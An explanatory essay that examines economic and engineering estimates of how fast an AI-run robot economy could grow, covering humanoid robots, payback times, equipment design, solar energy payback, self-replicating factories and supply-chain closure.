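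Forecasts that assume humanoid robots will do human jobs are conservative about the robots' shape but not about their skill. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn human dexterity, because it depends on about 17,000 touch receptors in the skin of the hand, which their designers do not try to reproduce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* replies that most jobs need much less than a human hand. Amputees farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People with anaesthetized fingertips fumble and grip too hard, but they can still lift a full glass without spilling it.

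The reply is fairly convincing for ordinary handling, though the people in these examples still have a human arm or shoulder, which no robot yet matches for strength, precision and give. Clumsiness would also slow robots down, but a robot working at a third of human speed would take only three times as long to pay for itself, and Binder's estimate leaves room for that.

### The payback sum

Binder's six-week payback time assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, doing work worth $30 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the robot does about $263,000 worth of work a year and covers its price in 0.114 years. Most full-size humanoids now cost more than $30,000, but Binder argues that a humanoid uses much the same parts as a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for around $13,500.

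An employer also pays for a worker's benefits, breaks, supervision and safety, so a robot saves more than the wage. But the robot needs a computer to control it, which Binder prices separately. A server with its share of a data centre costs about $425,000 and has roughly 30 times the computing power needed to match a human brain, according to a central estimate. If thirty robots shared one server, each would need another $14,000 of equipment, and the payback time would rise to about nine weeks. If each robot needed ten times as much computing power, the payback time would rise to nearly eight months. A tenfold increase is well within the uncertainty, because the plausible range for the brain estimate covers four orders of magnitude.

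Costs on this scale would also affect the whole economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Binder's later claim that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly is therefore too strong, although an economy doubling every 18 months would still grow far faster than any today.

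*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar estimate from a manual job with a salary of $50,000. It assumes that a robot could earn its owner at least five times that, or $250,000 a year. Robots might then multiply even faster than they could pay for themselves, because outside investors would want a share of the returns. Until the market was saturated, the limit would be how quickly factories could build robots, which a payback time does not measure.

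Forethought tries to correct for this in its five-month payback estimate. The price of its $100,000 robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. A manufacturer might recover the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, a second factory of the same size must be ready within one year, and the factory charge for each robot is ten times as high. In general, the charge is multiplied by the current recovery period divided by the doubling time.

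Suppose, for illustration, that $10,000 of the robot's price pays for the factory. If the doubling time is T years, what the robot earns in that time, at $240,000 a year, must cover its full cost:

240,000 × T = 90,000 + 10,000 × (10 / T)

The solution is T = 0.86, or about ten months. An item that makes up only a tenth of the price therefore doubles the payback time.

Doubling the robot population in five months would also require builders to finish new factories in weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar think would be very expensive and would probably need better technology. They judge that both corrections become minor at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to a year or less, assuming that perhaps half of a robot's cost today pays for human cognitive work that AI would do almost for free. They trust this method less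 than their estimate from manufacturing data.

Binder's growth rates do not need the same correction, because the input-output tables already include the factories that would make the robots. The six-week figure is a poor guide to how fast the economy could grow, though an investor might buy a robot because of it.

### Robots in production today

Humanoids are still a very small share of robot production. Epoch AI estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production had been doubling since 2022.

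| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot production has grown quickly in 2026, though estimates of how quickly vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of the year. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Figures from the research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), fall in between. They show that China shipped more than 19,000, which implies a world total of over 24,000.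 Counterpoint's total for the first nine months is more than 38,000, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, about as many as Epoch AI estimates for all of 2025.

These numbers are weak evidence of whether a human shape is useful in industry. Epoch AI found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots could not yet do much useful work. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reported that industrial use gained some ground in the first half of 2026. But in the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). A theme park may well pay extra for a robot because it looks like a person, a reason that does not apply to a steelworks.

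The human shape also makes a robot harder to produce. Each major joint needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. The world makes about 3 million of one important type, the planetary gearbox, each year, and the typical humanoid Epoch AI describes uses six, so the entire supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Copying the human hand more closely would make the shortage worse. The current version of Tesla's Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if much of the industry adopted similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

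Epoch AI estimates that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 100 to 200 million drones a year by then also seems achievable. A forecast that counts only humanoids could therefore underestimate how fast robots can be built wherever a simpler machine would do the job.

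### Work that needs a human shape

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses O*NET, an American database of occupations, to divide the jobs that a self-reproducing industrial economy would need into tasks and estimate how often a simpler machine would be enough. More than half of the tasks either disappear or need no body, because they consist of paperwork, routine data collection and coordination. Another 6% involve operating a machine such as a crane, which an AI could do through added sensors and a connection to the controls. Reading instruments and inspecting things make up 8%, and fixed sensors or a cheap drone could do most of that. The remaining 33% need movement and manual dexterity.

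About half of this manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can bring the work to the machine. Industrial arms have used welding torches and other tools bolted to their wrists for decades. But somebody had to program every movement in advance, and fitting an arm into a production line often cost several times as much as the arm. An AI that could see and plan would remove much of that expense without changing the arm. Some skilled work already needs no hand, such as detecting a crossed thread, which automatic screwdriving stations do by measuring the twisting force, though a person usually still feeds them the parts.

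Simple tools have also done better than many roboticists expected. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of manipulation tasks that Holson thought were beyond current systems. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder set, which nobody has completed. In factories, the hardest remaining job is routing flexible parts such as cables. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but none can assemble a car's bundle of cables from start to finish.

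Outdoor work makes up 32% of the manual share. Much of it involves large, heavy pieces, and machines such as excavators already supply the force. Binder suggests adapting the lifts that carry construction workers up a building by replacing the basket with robot arms. Nobody sells a general construction robot like this because, according to Binder, no controller until now has been capable of running one. That seems plausible, but Binder has not gone through the tasks one by one, so the estimate is less certain here than for factories.

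The human shape is most useful for the remaining 18%, which is installation, maintenance and repair. A repair robot has to reach faults in cramped spaces designed for human arms, and each fault is different. Binder expects "somewhat-humanoid" bodies to handle most of this work. But these tasks make up only about 6% of all labour in the machine economy, so the humanoid robot that forecasters use to represent every manual worker may have a clear advantage in only a small share of the work.

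Even that share depends on old buildings and equipment. In a plant designed for machines, cables could run where a robot can reach them, and modules could slide onto locating pins so that nobody has to align them by feel. A robot could replace a broken module and send it elsewhere for repair, as airlines and data centres often do now. The plant would still need gaps between its machines so that the robot could reach broken modules, but the gaps would only have to fit the robot and would not need handrails, lighting or a fire exit.

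Humanoids may nevertheless stay in use longer than this suggests. One general body made by the million could be cheaper than twenty specialized ones, and it could move to another job when the first one ended. Old plants would also keep running for years. Binder guesses that a few percent of tasks could not yet be automated, mostly work done by feel and out of sight, and that humans could keep doing them during the build-out. The humanoid assumption is therefore reasonable for the first years of an automated economy, but it becomes less so as machines build more factories for themselves.

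### What disappears with the workers

Robots that no longer need a human shape don't need workplaces designed for people either. Binder's first calculation left out household consumption but kept everything that firms buy because they have human workers. To estimate growth without those purchases, Binder goes through the 2017 tables line by line, covering both what industries use up each year and the buildings and equipment they own.

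| What firms buy or own | Treatment without human workers |
|---|---|
| Office buildings and shops | Removed |
| Rent | Office share removed, warehouse and industrial share kept |
| Meals and other services for staff | Removed |
| Legal, accounting, consulting and head-office services | Partly removed |
| Warehouses and industrial buildings | Cost reduced by 10% |
| Vehicles and mobile machinery | Cost reduced by 10% |
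| Materials, energy and most other equipment | Kept |

Professional services are only partly removed because an AI-run firm would have no use for employment law or payroll but would still need to audit its accounts and decide where to invest. Binder calls this split a crude estimate. The 10% reductions are also rough. They account for locker rooms, toilets and car parks in industrial buildings, and for cabs and dashboards in vehicles.

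With these changes, the growth rate rises from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, and the doubling time falls from about 12 months to nine and a half. Both rates assume that robots work around the clock with realistic downtime, and that builders match the fastest construction times ever achieved, with no waiting for permits. (The 0.68 is higher than the 0.59 in the earlier table mainly because it leaves out costlier mining and energy.) Binder's three other changes, to management, equipment durability and the use of more labour in place of machinery, raise the rate further to 1.28, so the workplace changes account for about a third of the total increase.

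Most of the gain comes from offices. They account for the largest saving in buildings and, through rent, the largest saving in yearly purchases. The second-largest saving in purchases comes from the administrative services that coordinate staff. Removing driver cabs, a more familiar example of human-centred design, saves much less, since Binder takes only a tenth off the cost of a vehicle for it.

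Binder trusts this adjustment more than the other three because it requires little speculation. An office building has no function if nobody works in it, and the calculation already includes the computers that would do the office work. By contrast, the gain from better management depends on how much of the gap between average and excellent factories an AI could close, and the gain from cheaper equipment depends on how quickly it would wear out.

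The exact size of the gain is less certain. The calculation includes robots, computers and their electricity, but leaves out other things that only machines might need, such as charging bays. It also assumes an economy with no human workers. If the law required human inspectors in every plant, or if people kept the repair jobs that are hardest to automate, plants would still need some toilets and walkways. The large saving on offices would remain, because a few inspectors would need little office space.

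### Designs without human conventions

Removing the offices leaves the rest of the 2017 factory unchanged. An AI might also design the factory's machines differently, and engineers have some evidence of what happens when a program searches for a design without copying earlier ones.

An early example is the radio antennas on Space Technology 5, three small satellites that NASA launched in 2006. A program designed the antennas by generating bent wires, simulating each one's signal, and repeatedly varying the best ones. The result looked like a mangled paper clip and had none of the symmetry of the spiral antenna that engineers would normally have used. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team changed how the program scored designs and soon had a new shape.

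In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators used a neural network to design circuits for wireless chips. Engineers usually build these circuits from elements whose behaviour they understand. The group instead trained the network to predict how almost any pattern of metal would affect radio waves, then searched for patterns with the behaviour it wanted. The patterns look random, and people have trouble explaining why they work, but the circuits the group built from them performed well. Sengupta warned that human designers still have to correct the method's mistakes.

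More recent work has produced designs for larger devices. In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space. Their program found unfamiliar layouts that, in simulation, could let astronomers survey up to 50 times as much of the universe, but nobody has built one. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. This change was much smaller but closer to practical use, and Google planned to include it in a future AI chip. Chip designers could check the change because AlphaEvolve wrote it in the language they already use. In 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, helped to design Binder's minimal solar power system, which is more than a single device but exists only as a calculation.

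These examples show that a familiar shape may be used only out of habit, but they are much weaker evidence about factories. An antenna has one function, a program can score it accurately in a simulator, and discarding a bad design takes almost no effort. A factory contains thousands of machines that wear out, break down and sit idle until others finish. No simulator captures all of that, and building a factory to test a design takes months. A component that works twice as well may not speed up a factory at all if the delay is somewhere else.

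People also set the limits in each of these searches. NASA's antenna had to fit on a particular satellite and communicate with existing ground stations. A machine-designed factory would likewise have to match its suppliers' voltages, screw threads and container sizes, and could change them only if the suppliers did too.

A factory designed for machines would not necessarily look as strange as the antenna either. Nobody has to repair the antenna's bent wire in orbit, so its shape can be as irregular as the physics allows. A factory needs constant repair, and standard modules with identical fittings make repair easier for robots as well as people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes plants with locating pins and replaceable modules, which would probably be more orderly than the factories people work in now.

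## The lifespan and size of equipment

Even if robots can swap a broken module in minutes, someone has to decide how long it should last and how big it should be. Engineers now design much industrial equipment to run for decades, at a size that suits the people who operate it. A forecaster who assumes that an AI-run economy would use the same equipment is also assuming the low interest rates and human operators that made those designs sensible.

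### Why slow growth favours durable machines

Suppose a firm can choose between two machines that do the same work. One costs $100,000 and lasts thirty years, and the other costs $60,000 and lasts five. The firm can compare them by calculating the constant yearly payment that would repay each price with interest over the machine's life. At a real interest rate of 5%, the payment is about $6,400 for the durable machine and $13,600 for the cheap one, so the firm should buy the durable one.

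In an economy that doubles every year, as in Binder's headline estimate, the cheap machine becomes the better buy. Money spent on the durable machine could have gone into equipment that doubles within the year, so tying it up costs about 69% a year instead of 5%. The yearly payments become $69,300 for the durable machine and $42,900 for the cheap one. The cheap machine's short life hardly matters, because when it wears out the economy is 32 times as large and can easily replace it. Over thirty years the economy would grow about a billionfold, so for most of its life the durable machine would be a negligible share of all equipment.

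Machines built to last thirty years therefore suit a slow-growing economy, whether humans or AIs own them. Because humans have only known slow growth, they can easily mistake durability for a permanent feature of good engineering. Durability would become worthwhile again if a machine economy ran out of room and stopped growing, and it would stay worthwhile wherever machines are hard to replace, such as on the seabed.

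Binder assumes that spending 10 or 20% less on a machine shortens its life only a little, but that deeper cuts shorten it more and eventually stop it from working. A foundation has to carry its load and a cable has to carry its current, even if nobody will need them next year. Binder had Claude estimate how far spending could be cut for each type of equipment. With these limits and no other change, the growth rate rises from 0.68 a year to a little under 0.85, and about half of the gain comes from buildings. No measurements support the individual limits, and Binder is not sure that builders could reach them.

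### Growth with existing methods

High wages have shaped factories as much as low interest rates have. Binder calculates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8% of the worker's current wage, so factories would save money by using more labour and less machinery. Such factories might resemble older American ones. Binder also calculates the maximum growth rate with free labour from US tables going back to 1947, and finds that it more than halved over seven decades. Firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed to make each tonne of steel. A 1947 mill with fifty workers and little machinery could multiply faster than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery, provided the fifty workers cost almost nothing.

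Binder then uses a computer to find the cheapest method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors are similar enough across the years for this, and some of the 97 can be compared in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. If old methods are allowed only for those, and firms also drop their offices and other spending on staff, the growth rate is 1.12 a year, a doubling time of about seven months. With all 97 sectors, better management and cheaper equipment, the growth rate is between 1.69 and 1.84, and the doubling time falls below five months.

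Another version keeps the 2017 methods and estimates how far firms would shift from machinery to labour. The best plants in an industry produce roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI managers could close about a third of that gap. With the savings on offices and equipment, this version gives Binder's combined rate of 1.28 a year, which would rise to 1.41 if equipment got as cheap as Claude's limits allow. Neither version needs new technology, and Binder's central estimate of four to eight months covers the results of both.

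The slower half of that range has better support because it requires little beyond removing the offices and comparing like with like. The faster half depends on several uncertain gains at once. For instance, the estimate of how readily firms swap machinery for labour comes from small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to a fall of more than 90%. Household consumption would also slow growth, as in Binder's earlier calculation.

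Cheaper equipment brings diminishing returns, too, because building it still takes time. In the simplest case the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

where r is the rate without delays and L is the construction time in years. If r is 2 and construction takes six months, g is about 1.13. Doubling r to 4, by getting twice as much from every machine, raises g only to about 1.7.

### Energy payback time

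Growing much faster than this would require new technology, and Binder looks first at energy. Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

The payback time limits growth. A field of N such panels yields 10N MJ a day. If all of that goes into making panels at 100 MJ each, the field gains N/10 panels a day, a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The maximum growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time. The doubling time is ln 2 × 10, or about seven days, which is shorter than the payback time because each new panel starts contributing before the rest are finished. An economy that runs on these panels cannot keep doubling faster than that, even if nothing else in it uses energy.

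Binder finds that in an economy run entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the power sector would need almost 19 months to produce enough to duplicate itself. Machine-tool makers would need about 29 days and steelworks about 19 days. This gap explains why switching to solar power slows the whole economy so much in Binder's calculations.

A reader of Forethought's research note raised the same problem, citing a review's estimate that solar panels have a payback time of one to four years and concluding that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. That minimum is slightly too long, since a payback time of one year allows doubling in about eight months. More importantly, another reader replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in a day or two on sunlight, so the limit comes from present-day panels and not from the laws of physics.

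### A power system that lasts one year

Manufacturers build today's solar panels to survive about 25 years outdoors, and most of the panels' mass serves that purpose. The parts of Binder's minimal solar power system need to last only one year. Its panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very well, each half a micrometre thick. The first layer absorbs visible light, and the second absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through the first.

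A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.08 MJ to make, roughly half of it for the plastic. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film turns a quarter of this into electricity, and dust, heat and wiring reduce that by a fifth, leaving 40 watts. At that rate, the film takes about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

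Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into storing and delivering power, because factories also need power at night and may be far from the sunniest land. To deliver an average of one watt around the clock at a distance of 1,000 kilometres, Binder's design requires 0.15 MJ to make the panels, 0.17 MJ for the batteries and 0.57 MJ for the cables, converters and transmission lines. The total is about 0.90 MJ, which a one-watt supply delivers in 10.4 days.

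Some of the parts would be poor purchases today. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They lose about 45% of the energy put in, compared with 10 to 15% for lithium-ion batteries, but the ore is nearly free and lithium-ion batteries take about ten times as much material. The converters use silicon switches because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly. This makes the converters' magnetic cores 2.7 times as heavy. The transmission lines are conventional, with bare aluminium conductors on steel towers. Batteries save energy overall at this distance, because a line without them would carry all its power by day and need about two and a half times as much conductor. The version without storage takes 12.3 days to produce as much energy as was used to build it.

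Better chemistry would shorten the payback time less than thinner panels do. Any technology needs a minimum amount of energy to extract metal from ore, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that. If every process reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow doubling in about seven days if factories cost nothing. But an aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and making the aluminium it produces in a year takes 62 million MJ. The cell must run for about 16 days before the energy that has gone into its product equals the energy in the cell itself. That is trivial for a cell that runs for years, but in a fast-growing economy most cells are new. Their average age is 1/g, so the energy cost of the factories rises with the growth rate. After adding up 36 such processes,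 Binder gets a payback time of 10.4 + 154g days, with g per day. Growth at the maximum rate then requires

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives g = 0.054 per day and a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials, build the factories and heat up the furnaces raises this to 16 days.

Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, and several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody makes these perovskite panels on a large scale, and a key catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Claude sized the factories, usually making them somewhat lighter than today's, and assumed that the delivery fleet's energy payback time would be about 19 times shorter than that of present-day trucking. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days instead of 13, before delays. The reader who worried about payback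 times also noted that a panel is useless if it cannot survive a windstorm, and the design's 11 grams of staples per square metre may not be enough. Even if the system requires five times as much energy as Binder estimates, its payback time would be under two months, far shorter than that of today's panels.

The 16-day doubling time is a limit on how fast the energy system could grow and is not a forecast for the economy, which also depends on robots, vehicles and computer chips. Binder has not redesigned their long supply chains in this way. In the calculation with existing technology, before construction delays are included, making all energy free shortens the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. If energy production started at today's world power use and doubled every 16 days, panels would cover all the land on Earth in under five months, before the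 first ones wore out. From then on, durable panels would be the better choice.

### Why smaller machines may copy themselves faster

Relying on human operators favours larger machines in two ways. A lathe has to be big enough for a machinist to reach the controls and see the work, even if it mostly makes small parts. A 300-tonne mining truck needs one driver, just as a 30-tonne truck does, so the larger truck spreads the driver's wage over more ore. Neither reason applies to machines without operators. *Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues, 2013) argues that automation and better manufacturing could reverse the "bigger is better" approach in transport, power generation and the processing of raw materials. It finds that mass-producing small units generally cuts capital costs about as much as building larger ones does.

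Small machines may also reproduce faster. In *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) describes a metal shed, one metre on each side, full of robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of the usual scale. He estimates that it would take about five weeks to copy itself. A machinist would need about a year to make all the machines in a full-sized machine shop. Feynman divides that time by four because the robots work around the clock, doubles it because they are clumsy, and divides it by five because of the smaller scale.

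The division by five follows from geometry. A part at one-fifth scale has 1/125 of the volume. If the cutting tool moves at its usual speed but makes a cut one-fifth as wide and one-fifth as deep, it removes 1/25 as much metal per second, so it finishes in a fifth of the time. Feynman suggests letting the small sheds multiply first and build larger machines only at the end.

This works for cutting metal, but other processes do not shrink as well. Electric motors and ovens take up relatively more space in a small workshop. Molten steel loses heat through its surface, and a small batch has more surface for each tonne, so Feynman guesses that a steel mill needs to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One such mill could supply about 15,000 sheds, which suggests an economy of small workshops around a few large furnaces. (The sheds would also need electronics from outside, and the five weeks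 do not include the time to make them.)

Nuclear reactors are another exception. Alva Energy's *Nuclear Engineering & Design Publishes Alva's Research on the Construction Economics* reports that reactor buildings and site works do not shrink in proportion to output. In the company's model, building 200 gigawatts of small light-water reactors could take up to twice as many construction workers as building the same capacity in large ones. Robots would make the labour cheaper, but they would still have to do the extra work.

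In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) plotted replication time against mass for 126 biological species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposals, and found that the time rises roughly with the fourth root of the mass. Something 10,000 times lighter would copy itself ten times faster. Feynman's fivefold reduction makes a workshop 125 times lighter, so by this rule it would work only about 3.3 times faster. Freitas and Merkle note that engines and motors follow the cube root instead, which gives Feynman's factor of five.

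The biological rule is too imprecise to predict a particular machine's copying time from its mass. It gives about ten years for a 100-tonne factory, but NASA's plan for a self-copying lunar factory of that mass assumed one year. A small Lego robot copied itself much faster than its weight would suggest, because it only had to assemble a few ready-made parts. Freitas and Merkle say that copying time also depends on the number of parts and the state of the raw material, and that nobody has yet established whether the rule applies to machines.

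Nanotechnology takes miniaturization to its limit. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that no physical law seemed to prevent people from arranging matter atom by atom. Freitas and Merkle suggest that nanoscale machines could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, twenty doublings would multiply their number a millionfold in less than six hours. (The book gives two and a half days, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) But nobody has built such a machine, and even one that worked would need energy. Binder argues that if nanomachines stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would still need batteries and conductors, and their energy supply would take weeks to double. Machines that used sunlight where it fell could do without both, and Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days for them.

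Forethought tries to estimate the final speed from learning curves, which record how costs fall as production rises. It starts with a doubling time of one year and fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and calculates that sunlight could power about a billion times as many. The final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly robots get easier to make as production grows. The sub-second result would require factories, mines and power stations to duplicate themselves that quickly too, and it mainly shows that a learning curve doesn't account for physical limits.

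### Bacteria, fruit flies and rats

Nobody can measure a mature robot economy, so forecasters look at living things, which already copy themselves. *Population Growth and Regulation*, by the ecologist Pianka, lists the fastest growth rates of various species under ideal conditions. The last column shows the doubling times these rates imply.

| Species | Maximum growth rate per day | Doubling time |
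|---|---|---|
| Gut bacterium (*E. coli*) | about 60 | 17 minutes |
| *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled animal-like organism | 1.24 | 13 hours |
| Flour beetle | 0.12 | 6 days |
| Brown rat | 0.015 | 46 days |
| Seventeen-year cicada | 0.001 | 1.9 years |

Fruit fly populations double faster than those of the beetles. Forethought calculates that two flies could become 202 in eight days, because a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day and an egg takes seven days to become an adult. That is a doubling time of just over a day, if every egg survives. Smaller animals do not always multiply faster, since cicadas are much lighter than rats but take about fifteen times as long to double.

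These species show that a physical system can copy itself within minutes, and that one with a brain can do so within days. The fruit fly is therefore evidence against the claim that physics forbids self-copying machines from doubling in less than a year. Forethought went further and treated such figures as an upper bound on speed, setting a limit of days or weeks for robots. When a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, because engineers might do better. Davidson added that the true limit might also be slower than the flies' rate, if nothing that simple can rebuild an economy.

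A bigger problem with using animals as a guide is that their doubling times leave out the work of producing their food. A fly in a laboratory bottle lives on food that plants grew and people prepared, much like a robot factory that doesn't have to make its own steel, chips and electricity. Pianka describes what happens when the food runs out. In 1911 people brought 25 reindeer to Saint Paul Island, off Alaska, and by 1938 there were more than 2,000. They had eaten most of the lichen, and in 1950 only eight were left.

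One of Forethought's readers proposed that AI redesign the flies' DNA so that they would first multiply at their usual speed and then merge into large working animals, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. If 1,000 flies doubled in number every two days, there would be enough for ten billion 100-kilogram robots after only 100 days. Davidson replied that metamorphosis rebuilds one animal rather than joining millions together, and that larger and more sophisticated animals generally reproduce more slowly. The flies would also weigh a billion tonnes, and the 100 days do not include the time needed to grow their food.

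Algae and duckweed are better comparisons, since they collect their own energy and build themselves from simple materials. The fastest algae double every couple of hours. But as Binder notes, they cannot generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances. Unlike an algal cell, which only has to copy itself, a machine economy has to make smelters, power lines and chip factories as well as robots. It can keep doubling only as fast as it can make enough of all of them.

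## Whether machines must copy the human supply chain

Algae get everything they need from water, air and sunlight, but a robot factory needs computer chips, which depend on mines, chemical works and toolmakers run by people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, asks when AI systems and their supporting machines could do without those people. Her test is whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The answer depends partly on how much of today's industry the AIs would have to reproduce.

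### Closure

Closure is the share of a self-reproducing industrial system's parts and inputs that the system can make itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, mentions earlier estimates that space manufacturing could reach 90 to 96% closure. Those estimates were for factories making other products, not copies of themselves. The remaining 4 to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

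A factory with 96% closure can still depend completely on its suppliers. Suppose a 100-tonne factory on the Moon makes 96 tonnes of a copy of itself each year and imports the other 4 tonnes, including all the chips. If the shipments stop, it cannot finish a single copy, because 96 tonnes of machinery with no controller produces nothing. Shipments of 4 tonnes a year are enough for only one new factory a year, however many are already running. Raising closure to 99% would let the same shipments supply four new factories a year, but growth would still be linear. At 96% closure, doubling the number of factories every year would require the shipments to double too, reaching 2,048 tonnes in the tenth year.

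The NASA team also applied the idea to energy and information. A factory that makes all its own parts but needs engineers on Earth to direct it lacks information closure. Advanced AI might direct the factory in their place, provided it knew what the engineers know.

### From von Neumann to the lunar factory

John von Neumann, whose growth rate Binder calculates, was the first to study seriously how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts, throws back any that aren't specified on the tape, and joins the right ones together. The machine follows the tape's instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it. This avoids the infinite regress that sceptics had predicted, in which a machine's complete description of itself would have to include a description of the description,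 and so on. Von Neumann later proved that self-copying was possible in a mathematical model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states.

But the parts in the imaginary sea are already finished, and if they are complex enough, self-replication becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. A real factory also has to make the fuse and the rest of the robot.

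A NASA team tried to design a factory that could make its own equipment from lunar soil. The initial "seed" would weigh 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Robots would melt the soil into a floor, dig up more soil, extract its elements, and cast and assemble new machines under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make its own weight in new equipment in one working year. The team chose 100 tonnes and one year as working assumptions, then checked whether they were plausible. Its component estimates, which it called crude, add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes.

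The team calculated how much the growing factory could produce each year in two cases.

| Working years | Each factory builds its own copy | All factories cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 5 | 1,600 tonnes | 8,300 tonnes |
| 10 | 51,200 tonnes | 1.2 million tonnes |
| 18 | 13 million tonnes | 3.7 billion tonnes |

The study's best-known figure, a million tonnes a year after ten years, assumes that factories work together to build new ones. Ten factories would build the next one in a tenth of a year, and it would then join the work immediately. This cuts the doubling time from a year to about eight months, as long as any number of factories can share the work without slowing one another down. The study also counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the long lunar night, so reaching a million tonnes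 a year would take twenty calendar years.

The team also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every element it needed. A factory that used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. The team's own design used 18 elements and needed only 45 kilograms. Copying the American mix would therefore require about 66 times as much digging, mostly to obtain small amounts of elements that are rare on the Moon.

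The design is less convincing about electronics, which the team left largely to a separate paper. The design allots about 3 tonnes to making them, but a single machine that prints today's most advanced chips weighs around 180 tonnes, more than the whole seed.

Full closure is certainly possible at some size, since human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines. But adding a machine to fill one gap can create others. Suppose a design has 10,000 kinds of part, and each kind, including those added later, requires on average half a new kind. The design grows by 5,000 kinds, then 2,500, and so on, levelling off at 20,000. If each kind requires 0.95 new ones, the total levels off at 200,000. If each requires one or more, the total never stops growing. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

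### Too many industries or too few

AI would not need every industry that people need. Binder's fastest-growing economy leaves out most of them, but a forecaster can easily assume that AI would need them all, including supermarkets, clothing factories and hospitals.

Food remains an industrial input for as long as the machines need human workers. If ten million people still repaired the robots and power lines, the machine economy would need farms, homes and clinics to keep them working. A forecast can leave out farms only if it also assumes that the machine economy does not rely on human workers.

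A forecast can also leave out too much of the supply chain. AIs use data centres and electricity directly, but to make more chips they would also need very pure quartz, silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and machines that print patterns a few billionths of a metre across. Even some features that seem to be there for people would have to stay. An advanced chip plant filters its air until a cubic foot contains at most 100 particles half a micrometre or more across. A plant without people could do without changing rooms, but it would still need the filters because they protect the chips.

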